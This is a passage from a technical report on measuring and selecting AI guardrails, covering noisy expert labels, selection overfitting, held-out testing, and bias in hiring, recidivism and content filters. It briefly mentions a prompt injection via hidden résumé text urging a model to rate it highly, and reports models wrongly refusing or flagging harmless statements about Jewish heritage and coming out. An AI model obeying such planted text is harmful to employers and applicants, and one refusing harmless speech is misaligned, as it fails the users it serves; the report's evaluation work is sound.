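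Guerdan and colleagues recommend preventing doubt where possible, for example by giving raters a clearly defined "maybe" option. Qwen Guard's "controversial" class gives the classifier a similar option. Where doubt remains, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets, although these take raters more effort. A developer who already has forced-choice labels can ask experts to label a small subset with both forced choices and response sets, then use the results to estimate how experts choose a label when in doubt. In the simulations, 100 such items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

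### Experts who disagree or change their minds

Even the most relevant experts often disagree. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that mental health clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose each reply had one right label out of two, and the clinicians were equally accurate and made mistakes independently. Each clinician would then be right about 82% to 87% of the time (own calculation), so even a guardrail that always gave the right label would match any one of them only that often.

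But disagreement need not mean that somebody made a mistake. Guerdan and colleagues separate three causes: raters may understand the case differently, they may slip, or they may find two options reasonable and have to pick one. For each item, they write

O = F(Eθ\*).

Here θ\* is the distribution of response sets that raters would give if they worked carefully, E contains the probabilities of slips, and F contains the probabilities of picking each option from a given response set. O is the distribution of forced choices, which is usually all the developer sees.

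Many combinations of causes produce the same O. If 60% of experts call a reply unacceptable, 60% may firmly believe that it is and 40% that it isn't, or all of them may find both labels reasonable and happen to choose in that ratio. In the first case, a large group of experts will consider the system wrong whichever label the developer adopts, so somebody has to decide whose standard applies. In the second, no expert would object to either label. A majority vote can't distinguish these cases because it gives "unacceptable" in both.

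Experts may also disagree with their own earlier labels, as the practitioners who used EvalGen did. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover some of those criteria only by grading. One person's labels from the start of a session may therefore follow a different rule from their labels at the end.

Developers can correct some of this drift by treating the first round of labelling as a draft. Once the criteria have settled, the experts write them down and relabel the early cases without seeing their first answers. It also helps to show the experts outputs from every candidate guardrail in mixed order. If they saw only one candidate's outputs while developing their criteria, they might never write a criterion for the typical faults of the other candidates.

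### How label errors distort the scores

Now suppose every case does have one right label, but the experts sometimes miss it. Medical researchers face this situation when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. They call recall *sensitivity* and one minus the false positive rate *specificity*.

Let π, r and f stand, as before, for the share of unacceptable replies and the guardrail's recall and false positive rate, all measured against the true labels. Let r_E and f_E be the same two rates for the experts' labels. If the guardrail and the experts make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed, then the recall that the developer measures is

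apparent recall = [π·r·r_E + (1 − π)·f·f_E] / [π·r_E + (1 − π)·f_E].

The denominator is the share of replies that the experts flag, and the numerator is the share that both the experts and the guardrail flag.

Take 1,000 replies, of which 100 are really unacceptable. The experts have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, so they flag 90 of the unacceptable replies and 90 of the 900 acceptable ones. The guardrail is better, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Of the 180 replies that the experts flagged, it flags on average 85.5 of the unacceptable ones and 4.5 of the acceptable ones. Its apparent recall is 90/180, or 50%. (All the figures in this example, here and below, are own calculations.)

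The guardrail looks so poor because half of the experts' flags are wrong, and the guardrail correctly ignores nearly all of those. The rarer the bad replies, the worse this becomes:

| Replies that are really unacceptable | Experts' flags that are wrong | Guardrail's apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 86% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 92% | 12.5% |

A developer who tests a good guardrail on realistic traffic, where harm is rare, could therefore reject it because of errors in the reference labels. This complicates the advice to test on the mix of cases expected in use. The same labelling errors lower measured recall much less in a balanced set.

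If errors in the expert labels lowered every guardrail's score equally, the developer could still select the best one. Expert errors that are independent of the guardrails' errors come close to this. When the experts are equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable replies, with accuracy a, a gap of d between the accuracies of two guardrails becomes a gap of (2a − 1)d in their agreement with the labels. With experts who are right 90% of the time, a lead of 5 points shrinks to 4, so the developer needs more cases to detect it.

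Errors that a guardrail shares with the labels are far more harmful, because they can reverse the ranking of guardrails. The table compares the accurate guardrail with two weaker ones that are each right in 90% of cases. One makes mistakes independently of the labels, and the other copies every mistake in them.

| Guardrail | Really correct | Agrees with labels | True F1 | F1 against labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
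| Accurate, independent errors | 95% | 86% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Weaker, independent errors | 90% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Weaker, copies the labels' errors | 90% | 100% | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The copier wins by a wide margin on both measures, although it makes twice as many mistakes as the accurate guardrail. It doesn't need to copy everything, either. If e_E and e_G are the error rates of the labels and the guardrail, and c is the share of cases that both get wrong, their rate of agreement is

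1 − e_E − e_G + 2c.

The weaker guardrail agrees with the labels at a rate of 0.80 + 2c, where c is the share of all replies on which it repeats a mistake in the labels. This rate exceeds the more accurate guardrail's 0.86 when c is above 0.03. The labels contain 100 mistakes per 1,000 replies, so the weaker guardrail will score higher if it repeats more than 30 of them.

The labels and the guardrail are likely to share errors when they have a common source. A classifier trained on Perspective API's scores, for example, would have an unfair advantage on Harsh and colleagues' prompts. Language models that learned from similar text may misread the same technical terms. Models can also share errors with people. If evaluators mark down applicants from unfamiliar colleges, and a model has learned the same prejudice from its training text, the prejudice raises the model's score. An instruction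 that removed the prejudice would lower the score, so the developer would discard the instruction.

### Remedies and their assumptions

If a developer knows how often the experts are wrong, some algebra recovers the guardrail's true recall. With independent errors,

r = [P(both flag) − f_E·P(guardrail flags)] / [P(experts flag) − f_E].

In the example, the guardrail flags 14% of the replies, the experts flag 18%, and both flag the same 9%. With f_E = 0.10, the formula gives (0.09 − 0.014)/(0.18 − 0.10) = 0.95, the correct recall. But the estimate depends heavily on f_E, the experts' false positive rate. If the true rate is 10%, assuming 8% lowers the estimate to 79%, and assuming 12% raises it to an impossible 122%. Measuring a false positive rate of 10% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require checking the experts' labels on about 860 acceptable replies. The formula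 also fails if the errors aren't independent. For the copier, it would give a recall above 100%, so the developer could at least tell that an assumption is wrong.

A second method is *adjudication*, in which a more careful expert, or a panel, rules on disputed cases. The panel should review every case on which any candidate guardrail differs from the labels. If it reviews only the cases where the leading guardrail differs, the copier keeps its lead, because it never differs from the labels. In the example, the accurate guardrail differs from the labels on 140 of the 1,000 replies, including 95 of the experts' 100 mistakes. After the panel corrects those mistakes, the accurate guardrail agrees with the labels on 95.5% of replies and the copier on 90.5%, both within half a percentage point of their true accuracy.

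A panel that reviews disagreements between the experts and the candidate guardrails can catch an expert's mistake only if at least one candidate didn't make the same mistake and the panel judges the case correctly. The panel members shouldn't know which label came from an expert and which from a guardrail, since they might defer to the expert. They should also review a random sample of the cases on which the experts and all the candidates agreed. If they find many mistakes there, the experts and the candidates probably share a blind spot.

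Using several raters reduces the effect of independent mistakes. If three experts are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right about 97% of the time, and the accurate guardrail's apparent recall at 10% prevalence rises from 50% to 76%, still well below its true recall of 95%. The gain shrinks as the raters share more of the same mistakes. Three doctors who follow the same outdated guideline will agree on the wrong label, and a guardrail's correct output will be counted as an error. The same could happen with the three language models that labelled Choi and colleagues' cases. A majority vote also counts reasonable minority opinions as errors, so the developer should keep the individual ratings alongside the final label.

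*Latent class models* don't need a reference standard. They treat the true label of each case as unknown and use the frequency of each combination of ratings to estimate how common each true label is and how often each rater gets it wrong. Two raters aren't enough, because they give only three independent proportions for five unknowns (the share of unacceptable cases, plus a recall and a false positive rate for each rater). Three raters give seven proportions for seven unknowns, so a solution usually exists, but no information is left to test the assumptions. Four raters give fifteen proportions for nine unknowns, which makes some testing possible.

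The basic version of these models assumes that every case has one true label and that the raters' errors are independent given that label. The first assumption fails for the doubtful replies that Guerdan and colleagues describe, and the second fails for the copier. Suppose an analyst enters the experts, the copier and the accurate guardrail as three raters. The experts and the copier always agree, so the model fits the data perfectly by treating their shared labels as the truth. It would estimate that neither makes mistakes and that the accurate guardrail catches only half of the unacceptable replies. To discover the error, the developer needs evidence beyond the three sets of labels, such as a panel's review of a random sample of cases.

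## How selection overfits the reference set

Even with perfect labels, a developer who picks the guardrail with the highest score tends to pick one that scored well partly because the sampled cases happened to suit it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate.

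Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options of equal value, each estimated with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85. The excess shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option can then rank first with a smaller error in its favor. Their 2007 correction shows that the excess shrinks more slowly than the article first reported. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate is still 0.54 too high on average, not 0.22, and the analyst picks the best option only 73% of the time.

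### The winner among 128 combinations

Suppose seven guardrail instructions have no effect, so the model's true accuracy is 70% under each of the 128 combinations. (The figures are my own calculations.) On 500 labelled cases, the standard error of a measured accuracy is √(0.70 × 0.30/500), or about 2 percentage points. The highest of 128 independent scores is on average about 2.6 standard errors above the mean, so the best-scoring combination will appear to be about 75% accurate, and the developer would report a five-point gain that is due to chance.

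The next table shows how much the winner's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy, on average, when every candidate has a true accuracy of 0.70 and the candidates' errors are independent.

| Candidates | 500 cases | 4,870 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 128 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| 1,024 | 0.067 | 0.021 |

Comparing more candidate guardrails slowly increases the inflation in the selected guardrail's score. Adding reference cases reduces this inflation in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, but does not correct systematic errors in the labels.

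Real combinations tend to get the same cases right and wrong, because they run on the same model and share many instructions. An easy sample therefore raises all their scores together without favoring any candidate. Only cases that one candidate gets right and another gets wrong can produce a lucky winner. Two candidates with independent errors and an accuracy of 0.70 would differ on 42% of cases. If every pair of combinations differed on only 10%, the inflation would fall by about half, to 0.026 on 500 cases and 0.008 on 4,870.

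If all the candidates are equally good, picking the luckiest one only produces a misleading score. If they differ in quality, luck can also lead the developer to pick a worse one. For example, three guardrails with true accuracies of 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72 are about one standard error apart when tested on 500 cases. By Smith and Winkler's figures, the developer would then fail to pick the best guardrail about a quarter of the time.

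### How a better score can mean a worse system

Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied this problem in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, using small classifiers whose settings a developer tunes on labelled data. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 cases each. During tuning, the error that guided the process kept falling, but the average error on new data fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because further tuning fitted chance patterns in the sample.

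They also found that giving a developer more options can make the result worse. They compared a classifier with one adjustable scale for all its input features to a version with a separate scale for each feature. The second version was significantly more accurate on only one of 13 standard data sets, even though it can reproduce the first exactly and its best settings must therefore be at least as good. On heart-disease records, it scored better during selection but then misclassified 22.8% of new cases, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version. Choosing from a long list of candidate instructions carries the same risk when the reference set is small.

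Choosing settings by a Bayesian method can also overfit. Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison with settings chosen by Bayesian evidence, a measure of how probable a model makes the observed data, and the more flexible version again did worse on the heart-disease records. For very small data sets, they recommend averaging over the possible settings instead of choosing one. Two of Das Antar and colleagues' rules, the sample cut-off and the Bernoulli toss, average over combinations in a sense, but their 1/KL weights don't become more conservative when there are few cases.

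### Selecting and scoring on the same cases

A developer who scores the winner on the cases used to select it will report an inflated figure. Cawley and Talbot measured this bias by tuning two settings on all the available data and then estimating the error rate with those settings fixed. They then repeated the tuning within each split of the data, without using the cases on which they measured the error. The first procedure gave a lower error rate on all 13 data sets. The rates were 26.3% and 27.5% for breast cancer records, and 3.7% and 4.3% for thyroid records. Many of the gaps were as large as the typical difference between competing classifiers.

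Das Antar and colleagues calculated their final F1 scores on the same cases they used for selection, so the scores have this weakness. The training and test split they describe is only for the surrogate, so the surrogate's 91% doesn't show how well the selected guardrails would match expert labels on new résumés. Even the 91% may be too high. The researchers sampled each résumé at least 21 times on average (own calculation), under different instructions, and they don't mention keeping all the samples of a résumé on the same side of the split. If they didn't keep them together, the surrogate had already trained on nearly every résumé in its test.

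This reuse affects some published scores more than others. The "fixed best" combination is the one with the highest F1 on these cases, so its score is partly due to luck. If all 128 combinations were equally good and made independent errors, the highest score would still exceed a typical one by about 0.019 on the résumés and 0.016 on the defendants (own calculation). The reported gains over no guardrail are 0.03 on the résumés and 0.01 on the defendants. Luck alone could account for the gain on the defendants, though overlap between the combinations makes this less likely.

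The mean cut-off benefits less from this kind of luck, because the 1/KL score uses only the label totals, so a combination can't score higher by happening to match particular cases. Its tie with the best fixed combination is therefore slightly more impressive than it looks. The Bernoulli toss's better result is harder to explain, because the baseline it beats already benefits from luck.

Holding back some of the résumés for a final test would have removed the effect of luck on the winner's score. But G3, the instruction with the research findings, should do well even on the held-back résumés, because it describes the high-quality résumés in this particular collection, down to their email addresses. Only résumés from another source could show whether G3 is useful to an employer.

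### Benchmark scores that don't carry over

When developers choose a classifier from a published table, it may already be overfitted to the reference set, because its vendor may have trained on the set's prompts or used its scores to pick the best training run. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten classifiers and found that the top-ranked classifier's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public benchmark prompts to 33.8% on new prompts.

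All ten classifiers scored at least 6.5 points lower on the new prompts. With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far less than the leader's fall of 57. Young suspects that the classifiers had seen the public prompts in training. The comparison can't confirm this, because the new set contains a larger share of prompts that a classifier should block and may be harder. Young recommends judging classifiers mainly by how well they generalise. The score on the new prompts is a safer basis for choosing than the size of the fall, because a classifier that did equally badly on both sets would show no fall.

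A single average can also hide large differences between sources. Qwen Guard had the highest recall in Harsh and colleagues' comparison. It caught every unsafe prompt from one of the four source collections but only 55% of those from another, while the next four classifiers caught all the unsafe prompts from that second collection. The second collection supplied only 154 of the 43,393 unsafe prompts, so the misses barely affected Qwen Guard's overall recall. A developer whose users send prompts like those would have chosen badly by picking Qwen Guard for its overall recall.

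Some benchmark averages are too close together to separate the candidates. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters, with three larger models of up to 7 billion. LeanGuard gives its verdict directly, while Na lists the other three as writing out their reasoning first. The four models' average F1 scores on 13 public test sets all lie between 82.0% and 83.0%. Retraining LeanGuard from different random starting points moved its average by about a quarter of a point, so part of that range is noise. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy to reward reasoning.

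The choice of measure may matter as much as the difficulty of the cases. Na also adjusted LeanGuard and a reasoning classifier so that each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases. At that setting, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful cases and the reasoning classifier caught 10.1%. For a developer who can tolerate very few wrongful blocks, this gap matters far more than a point of average F1. However, Na developed LeanGuard. Na also had to derive the reasoning classifier's score from the probability of its verdict word, which may not be the best way to use that classifier.

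### Replacing the model

Das Antar and colleagues warn that guardrails chosen for one model may not suit another. This also applies when a company upgrades to its supplier's next model, which may differ in its training and in how sensitive it is to instructions. Suppose that half the résumés are good but the old model rates 60% of all the résumés "high", and that an instruction to be stricter lowers this share by ten points. If the new model already rates half of them "high", the same instruction would lower the share to 40% and probably make the results worse. Das Antar and colleagues also note that a guardrail may have little influence if the model has already learned the same behaviour in training.

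Running the old winner on the new model shows whether it still works, but not whether it is still the best choice, because the instructions may interact differently in the new model. Repeating the full search would take as much work as the first one, and the developer couldn't reuse the old surrogate, because it imitates the old model. With less work, the developer can test the old winner, a few runners-up and the model with no guardrail, and repeat the full search only if the old winner no longer scores best.

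The experts' old labels remain valid for any model if they labelled inputs such as résumés, but if they labelled a model's replies, they have to label again because the new model will write different ones. For the same reason, the developer has to retest a classifier that screens replies, while one that screens users' messages is less affected. Suppliers can update a model without changing its name, so it helps to record the exact version and rerun a small fixed set of cases at regular intervals.

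### How large a held-out set must be

The most direct safeguard is a held-out set, because luck that helped a guardrail win selection doesn't carry over to cases that weren't used to choose it. But the set has to be large enough to detect the difference that matters. Suppose two guardrails have true accuracies of 0.70 and 0.73. On 500 cases, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.02. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.029, almost as large as the gap itself, so a test would detect the gap less than one time in five. The table shows how many cases give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level (own calculations).

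| Share of cases that only one of the two gets right | Held-out cases needed |
|---|---|
| 41% (independent errors) | about 3,550 |
| 20% | about 1,740 |
| 10% | about 860 |

The smaller numbers are possible because both guardrails run on the same cases. McNemar's test, which Young uses, takes advantage of this by ignoring every case that both get right or both get wrong. If *b* cases are right only under the first guardrail and *c* only under the second, the test statistic is

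χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 860 cases and disagreement on 10% of them, a three-point lead means that the better guardrail wins about 56 of the 86 disputed cases. The statistic is then 26²/86, or about 7.9.

Young compared every pair of ten classifiers and divided the significance level by 45 to correct for making 45 comparisons. A developer who compares only the winner with the unguarded model on the held-out set makes one comparison and doesn't need this correction.

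The main burden is expert time. At five minutes a case, 860 labels take about 72 hours. Using existing labels saves this time but leaves fewer for selection. The developer must also keep copies of a record on the same side of the split. Das Antar and colleagues' set of defendants appears to contain repeated records, so a random split would put some of the same people on both sides. Up-sampling after the split avoids this.

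### Other safeguards

With only a few hundred labels, a developer may not be able to spare a held-out set. *Nested cross-validation* uses each case for both purposes, but never in the same round:

1. Divide the cases into, say, five parts.
2. Put one part aside and run the whole selection on the other four.
3. Score the winner on the part put aside.
4. Repeat until each part has been put aside once, then average the five scores.
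5. Run the selection on all the cases to choose the guardrail for use.

The five rounds may choose different winners, so the average measures how well the selection procedure works rather than how good any one guardrail is. If the winner changes often, the data probably can't separate the leading candidates. The second step must include every choice that depends on the labels because, as the textbook section *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains, resampling can't measure the effect of selection done outside it.

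Cawley and Talbot warn that this procedure takes a lot of computing time, because a classifier has to be retrained in every round. Testing guardrail instructions this way takes much less, because the developer can store the model's answer for each combination and case, then only add up the stored answers in each new round. The procedure doesn't suit tools such as EvalGen, where people revise their criteria as they read outputs, because they can't forget those outputs before the next round.

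A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a developer checks the score, rewrites an instruction and checks again, the set has become part of the selection. If ten equally good versions were tested on the same 500 held-out cases and their errors were independent, the best score would be about three points too high. The developer can fix the number of checks in advance and replace the set once they are used up, but this takes longer and requires more labels.

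Reporting every candidate, including abandoned wordings, costs almost nothing and lets readers judge how much luck the winner may have had. It also makes a correction possible. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods that adjust each estimate for its uncertainty. A simple version moves the winner's score towards the average of all the candidates:

adjusted score = average + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (score − average).

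Here σ is the standard error of one score and τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies. Suppose 128 accuracies, each measured on 500 cases, average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.025. If the errors are independent, sampling error accounts for about two thirds of the variance. A winning score of 0.765 then gives an estimated true accuracy of about 0.72 (own calculation).

Of these safeguards, only fresh cases from actual use test the guardrail on current users and the current model. Experts must keep reviewing them for as long as the system runs, and some outcomes, such as whether someone reoffends within two years, take a long time to observe. Rare harms also require large samples. If 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten harmful ones, too few to measure recall precisely. The developer can find more by sampling flagged messages more heavily,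 but experts must still read some of the messages the guardrail passed to find the harms it missed.

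## When the best match is the wrong behaviour

A large reference set and a held-out test can make a guardrail's score reliable, but the score still measures only agreement with recorded cases. A guardrail can agree with those cases for reasons unrelated to good decisions, or disagree because it forbids something the developer has good reason to forbid. Collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't solve either problem.

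### Instructions that restate the labelling rule

The three résumé instructions about quality come almost word for word from Bertrand and Mullainathan's article.

| Instruction | Wording of the instruction | Wording of the article | Subject of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | "labor market experience, career profile, the existence of gaps or holes in employment" | "labor market experience, career profile, existence of gaps in employment" | How the economists sorted the résumés |
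| G2 | "summer or while-at-school employment experience, volunteering experience, extra computer skills" | The same words | Credentials they added to the better résumés |
| G3 | "a little more labor market experience and fewer holes in their employment history" | The same words | How the two groups of résumés then differed |

Das Antar and colleagues classify G1 and G2 as expert hypotheses and G3 as an empirical finding. But the sentence behind G3 describes résumés that the economists themselves had sorted and improved, so it is not evidence of which applicants did well in a job or impressed an employer. GPT-4o receives the labelling rule from G3 and labels résumés by it.

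This makes G3 a useful check on the method. Researchers often test a detector by planting something it should find, and here the method did select an instruction that carries real information about the labels. The check would be more convincing if G2, which lists the exact credentials the economists added, had also passed.

The callbacks in the same study also give partial evidence on whether G3 identifies good applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers responded more often to applicants with more experience, honours, special skills or an email address, which is consistent with G3. But gaps in employment appeared to raise the chance of a callback, and computer skills appeared to lower it. About 8.7% of the "high" résumés and 7.3% of the "low" ones received callbacks (own calculation from the published rates). Even a model that reproduced every label would therefore select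 résumés that employers responded to only slightly more often than the rest.

The labels also leave out things an employer might care about. The economists chose résumés to fit each advertisement, so the two groups have similar levels of education. Even a sensible instruction to reward relevant education would therefore have no advantage in selection.

A developer can catch this problem by comparing each candidate instruction with the documents that describe the labelling. It also helps if the person who writes the instructions hasn't read those documents. Sometimes the overlap is intentional. For example, a company that wants a model to apply its hiring policy should put the policy in the prompt. A good match then shows that the model follows the policy, but not that the policy leads to good hires.

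### Prohibitions that lower the score

Das Antar and colleagues defend rejecting the instructions to ignore a defendant's name, gender and ethnicity, arguing that these attributes may be legitimate context. In hiring, by contrast, they think demographic details are more likely to introduce bias than to reduce it.

The argument is partly convincing for gender. Suppose that 30% of women and 50% of men with the same criminal record reoffend. If the two groups are equally large, the best prediction for a model that ignores gender is 40% for everyone, which overstates each woman's risk by ten points (own example). If a judge detained a woman because of that prediction, she would have reason to complain.

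However, the argument conflicts with other parts of the article. The researchers also write that these attributes are "not directly predictive" of reoffending, and they up-sampled the records to balance outcomes across gender and ethnicity. If every group contains the same proportion of reoffenders, knowing only a defendant's gender or ethnicity doesn't help predict the label. The attributes could still help in combination with others, for example if a prior conviction predicted more for men than for women, but the researchers report no analysis of this. A name seems even less likely to provide legitimate context. The instructions may have failed simply because they changed how often GPT-4o predicted reoffending. The results don't support the contrast with hiring either, since the method also rejected the instructions to ignore names and gender on résumés when the researchers tested all seven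 instructions together.

A more basic objection is that the case for a prohibition does not rest on predictive accuracy. Courts exclude some unlawfully obtained evidence even when it would help a jury reach the truth. Similarly, someone can think that a court should not judge defendants by their ethnicity even if ethnicity predicts reoffending well. Selection by matching evaluates the prohibition only by its effect on accuracy. If the model does not use ethnicity, the prohibition changes nothing, and whether the developer keeps it is a matter of chance. If the model does use ethnicity and this improves the match, the prohibition is needed, but it lowers the score and the developer discards it.

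The simplest solution is to fix such rules before selection begins. A developer can put the prohibitions among the directions that the method keeps the same in every query, and choose only among the remaining guardrails:

maximise score(g), subject to gᵢ = 1 for every guardrail i in F,

where F is the set of fixed rules. With three of the seven reoffending instructions fixed, the search would cover 16 combinations instead of 128 (own calculation). The fixed rules should be in the prompt during the search, because they may interact with the other instructions.

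Running the search with and without the fixed rules shows how much the rules reduce agreement. If the best F1 score is 0.66 without them and 0.64 with them, the people responsible for the system can decide whether the prohibition justifies losing 0.02. They should also consider arguments like the one about women's risk, since a fixed rule can be a mistake and a low agreement score alone can't show whether it is.

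A fixed instruction may still fail if the model doesn't follow it. Deleting names with ordinary code is more reliable, although Das Antar and colleagues point out that a model could still infer gender and ethnicity from details such as education or work history. A developer can therefore also set a limit on the outputs, for instance that no more than 1% of decisions may change when only the name changes.

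### Callbacks as the reference

A developer who distrusts the economists' quality labels might use the employers' callbacks instead, since these show what real employers did. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, résumés with White-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, 50% more often than equivalent résumés with African American-sounding names (6.45%). The economists assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

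A model that matched these callbacks perfectly would recommend about 97 of every 1,000 applicants with White-sounding names and 65 of every 1,000 with African American-sounding names. It would also give less weight to good credentials when the applicant had an African American-sounding name. A higher-quality résumé raised callbacks by 27% for White-sounding names but by only 8% for African American-sounding names, and the 8% increase could have been due to chance. An instruction to ignore names would worsen the match, so the selection method would reject it.

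Improving the agreement measure doesn't help. Suppose one model gives every applicant an 8.05% chance of a callback, while another gives 9.65% or 6.45% depending on the name. With 4,870 résumés split equally between the two groups, the case-by-case likelihood is about 4,800 times higher for the model that uses names (own calculation). More data would increase that ratio. The 1/KL score uses only totals, so it would be the same for both models and wouldn't reveal the discrimination.

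Removing names from the résumés would not necessarily solve the problem. Employers also responded more often to applicants who lived in Whiter, richer or better-educated neighbourhoods. The economists assigned addresses at random, but real applicants' addresses are often connected with race. A model that matched callbacks could therefore reproduce part of the racial gap through addresses.

More recent callback data have similar problems. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) reports on 36,880 applications sent to 9,220 US job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. The invented applicants were all new college graduates. Those who were not White men needed about 15% more applications to get the same number of callbacks as White men. In management jobs, Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men got 18% to 28% fewer callbacks than otherwise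 identical White men.

The gaps varied with the type of job. Black men trailed White men by 5.1 percentage points in management but by 1.7 points in office and administrative work. Braun and colleagues also found smaller gaps where employers could rely on verifiable criteria such as tests and certificates. Two of the credentials they assigned at random, a client-facing internship and data skills, narrowed the gap by about four points in jobs that left little to the employer's discretion, but did not narrow it in jobs that left more. The comparison between jobs can't prove that the screening method causes the difference, because the jobs differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that callbacks are least trustworthy as a reference for jobs where hiring depends on personal judgement. These are also the jobs where a developer has the fewest objective criteria to use instead.

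### Agreement through surface cues

A safety classifier can match most labels by reacting to words or writing styles that often accompany harm. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, examined sentences containing neutral terms for marginalised groups in HateXplain, a collection of human-labelled posts. The labellers had marked 85% of these sentences as hate speech. A filter that flagged them all would match the labels 85% of the time, but it would also block people who describe their own lives or reply to abuse.

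Hartmann and colleagues found this kind of error in five commercial moderation services, which they tested in 2024 with more than five million queries. The services relied heavily on identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", flagged some harmless descriptions and replies to hate speech, and missed hatred expressed in less obvious language. Perspective API missed 21% of hateful comments in a set of mostly explicit examples but 75% in a set of implicit ones. Harsh and colleagues' comparison relies on Perspective API for scoring, so a classifier that correctly recognised implicit hatred could score lower. The services may have improved since 2024.

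General-purpose language models make similar mistakes. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3-8B refused to engage with a statement about the writer's Jewish heritage, citing discrimination. When Hu (2026) used language models as moderators in *Safety-Flag*, two flagged a harmless sentence about coming out to one's parents. Another model passed a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children.

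Dialect can act as a surface cue too. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts in each of five English dialects without changing the requested image. The table shows the results for one open-source filter, NSFW-T, with its discriminability calculated for this report.

| Variety of English | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Discriminability (d′) |
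|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 1.58 |
| African American Vernacular | 88.1% | 32.4% | 1.64 |
| Chicano | 76.1% | 43.8% | 0.87 |

Writing prompts in African American Vernacular English made the filter much more likely to flag them but hardly changed how well it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones (its discriminability). A developer who looked only at recall would think the filter worked better for users of this dialect. With Chicano English, discriminability fell by almost half.

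Other combinations of filter and dialect produced different errors. NSFW-T flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in Standard American English, while OpenAI's moderation service caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in Jamaican and African American Vernacular English. Kim and colleagues also added random typos that changed the prompts' numerical representation about as much as dialect did. The filters reacted differently to the typos, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the results. A language model wrote the dialect prompts, so they may not represent how speakers of these dialects write.

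An overall average can hide such errors. If one user in twenty writes in African American Vernacular English and the rest write in Standard American English, NSFW-T's overall false positive rate is 16.4%, only slightly above the 15.6% for Standard American English alone (own calculation). But the filter blocks harmless prompts from the smaller group at twice the rate.

### Subgroup scores and paired cases

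Calculating recall and the false positive rate separately for each group would expose the dialect problem. Measuring a false positive rate of about 15% to within five percentage points takes roughly 200 harmless cases per group (own calculation).

Hartmann and colleagues note that comparing subgroup scores assumes that the labels are valid and that the cases from each group are similar. A model that perfectly reproduced employers' callbacks would have a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both groups of applicants, even though it recommended far more people with White-sounding names.

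Paired cases avoid this problem. The developer changes one attribute that should not matter, such as the name on a résumé, and checks whether the output changes. The cases don't need labels, but someone has to judge that the change is irrelevant. Hartmann and colleagues built over 25,000 pairs of artificial sentences by swapping a term for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group. They used simple, neutral wording because a swap can change the meaning of a more complicated sentence.

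Some decisions may change because the model's answers vary at random, so the developer should also run identical inputs twice to measure this variation. The direction of the changes also matters. If swapping names changes 20 decisions in 1,000 pairs, a split of ten in each direction could be random variation, but 19 to one would be strong evidence of bias. If no decision changes in 300 pairs, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of change is below about 1% (own calculation).

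Names and dialect need separate tests because a model could pass a test that swaps names and still treat dialect speakers badly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it.

A guardrail that gives every case the same label would pass all these tests, since its output never changes. The developer therefore also needs pairs in which the wording stays similar but the correct label changes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained on such pairs, with sensitive words such as "firearm" in both harmful and legitimate requests. *SafetyPairs* (2025) applies the same idea to images, using more than 1,500 pairs that differ only in the feature that makes one image unsafe. These pairs were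 harder for guard models to classify than the images in an existing data set. A developer who trains a guardrail on such pairs needs different pairs to test it.

### Severe harms missing from the reference set

Agreement with a reference set doesn't measure how well a guardrail handles dangers that the set doesn't contain. No résumé from 2001 includes hidden text telling a language model to rate it highly, so the résumé collection can't show which guardrails would resist that trick. Gaps in coverage can also make a classifier look better than it is. In Hu's comparison, ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50% of the harmful items. It would probably have looked much better on a reference set limited to those four types.

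Including a few severe cases in a reference set hardly changes the ranking of guardrails. For example, a reference set might contain 1,000 harmful messages, two of which ask for help with a weapon that could kill many people. Guardrail A misses both of these but catches 95% of the other 998, while guardrail B catches both and 90% of the others. A ranks higher on recall, with 94.8% against 90.0% (own example).

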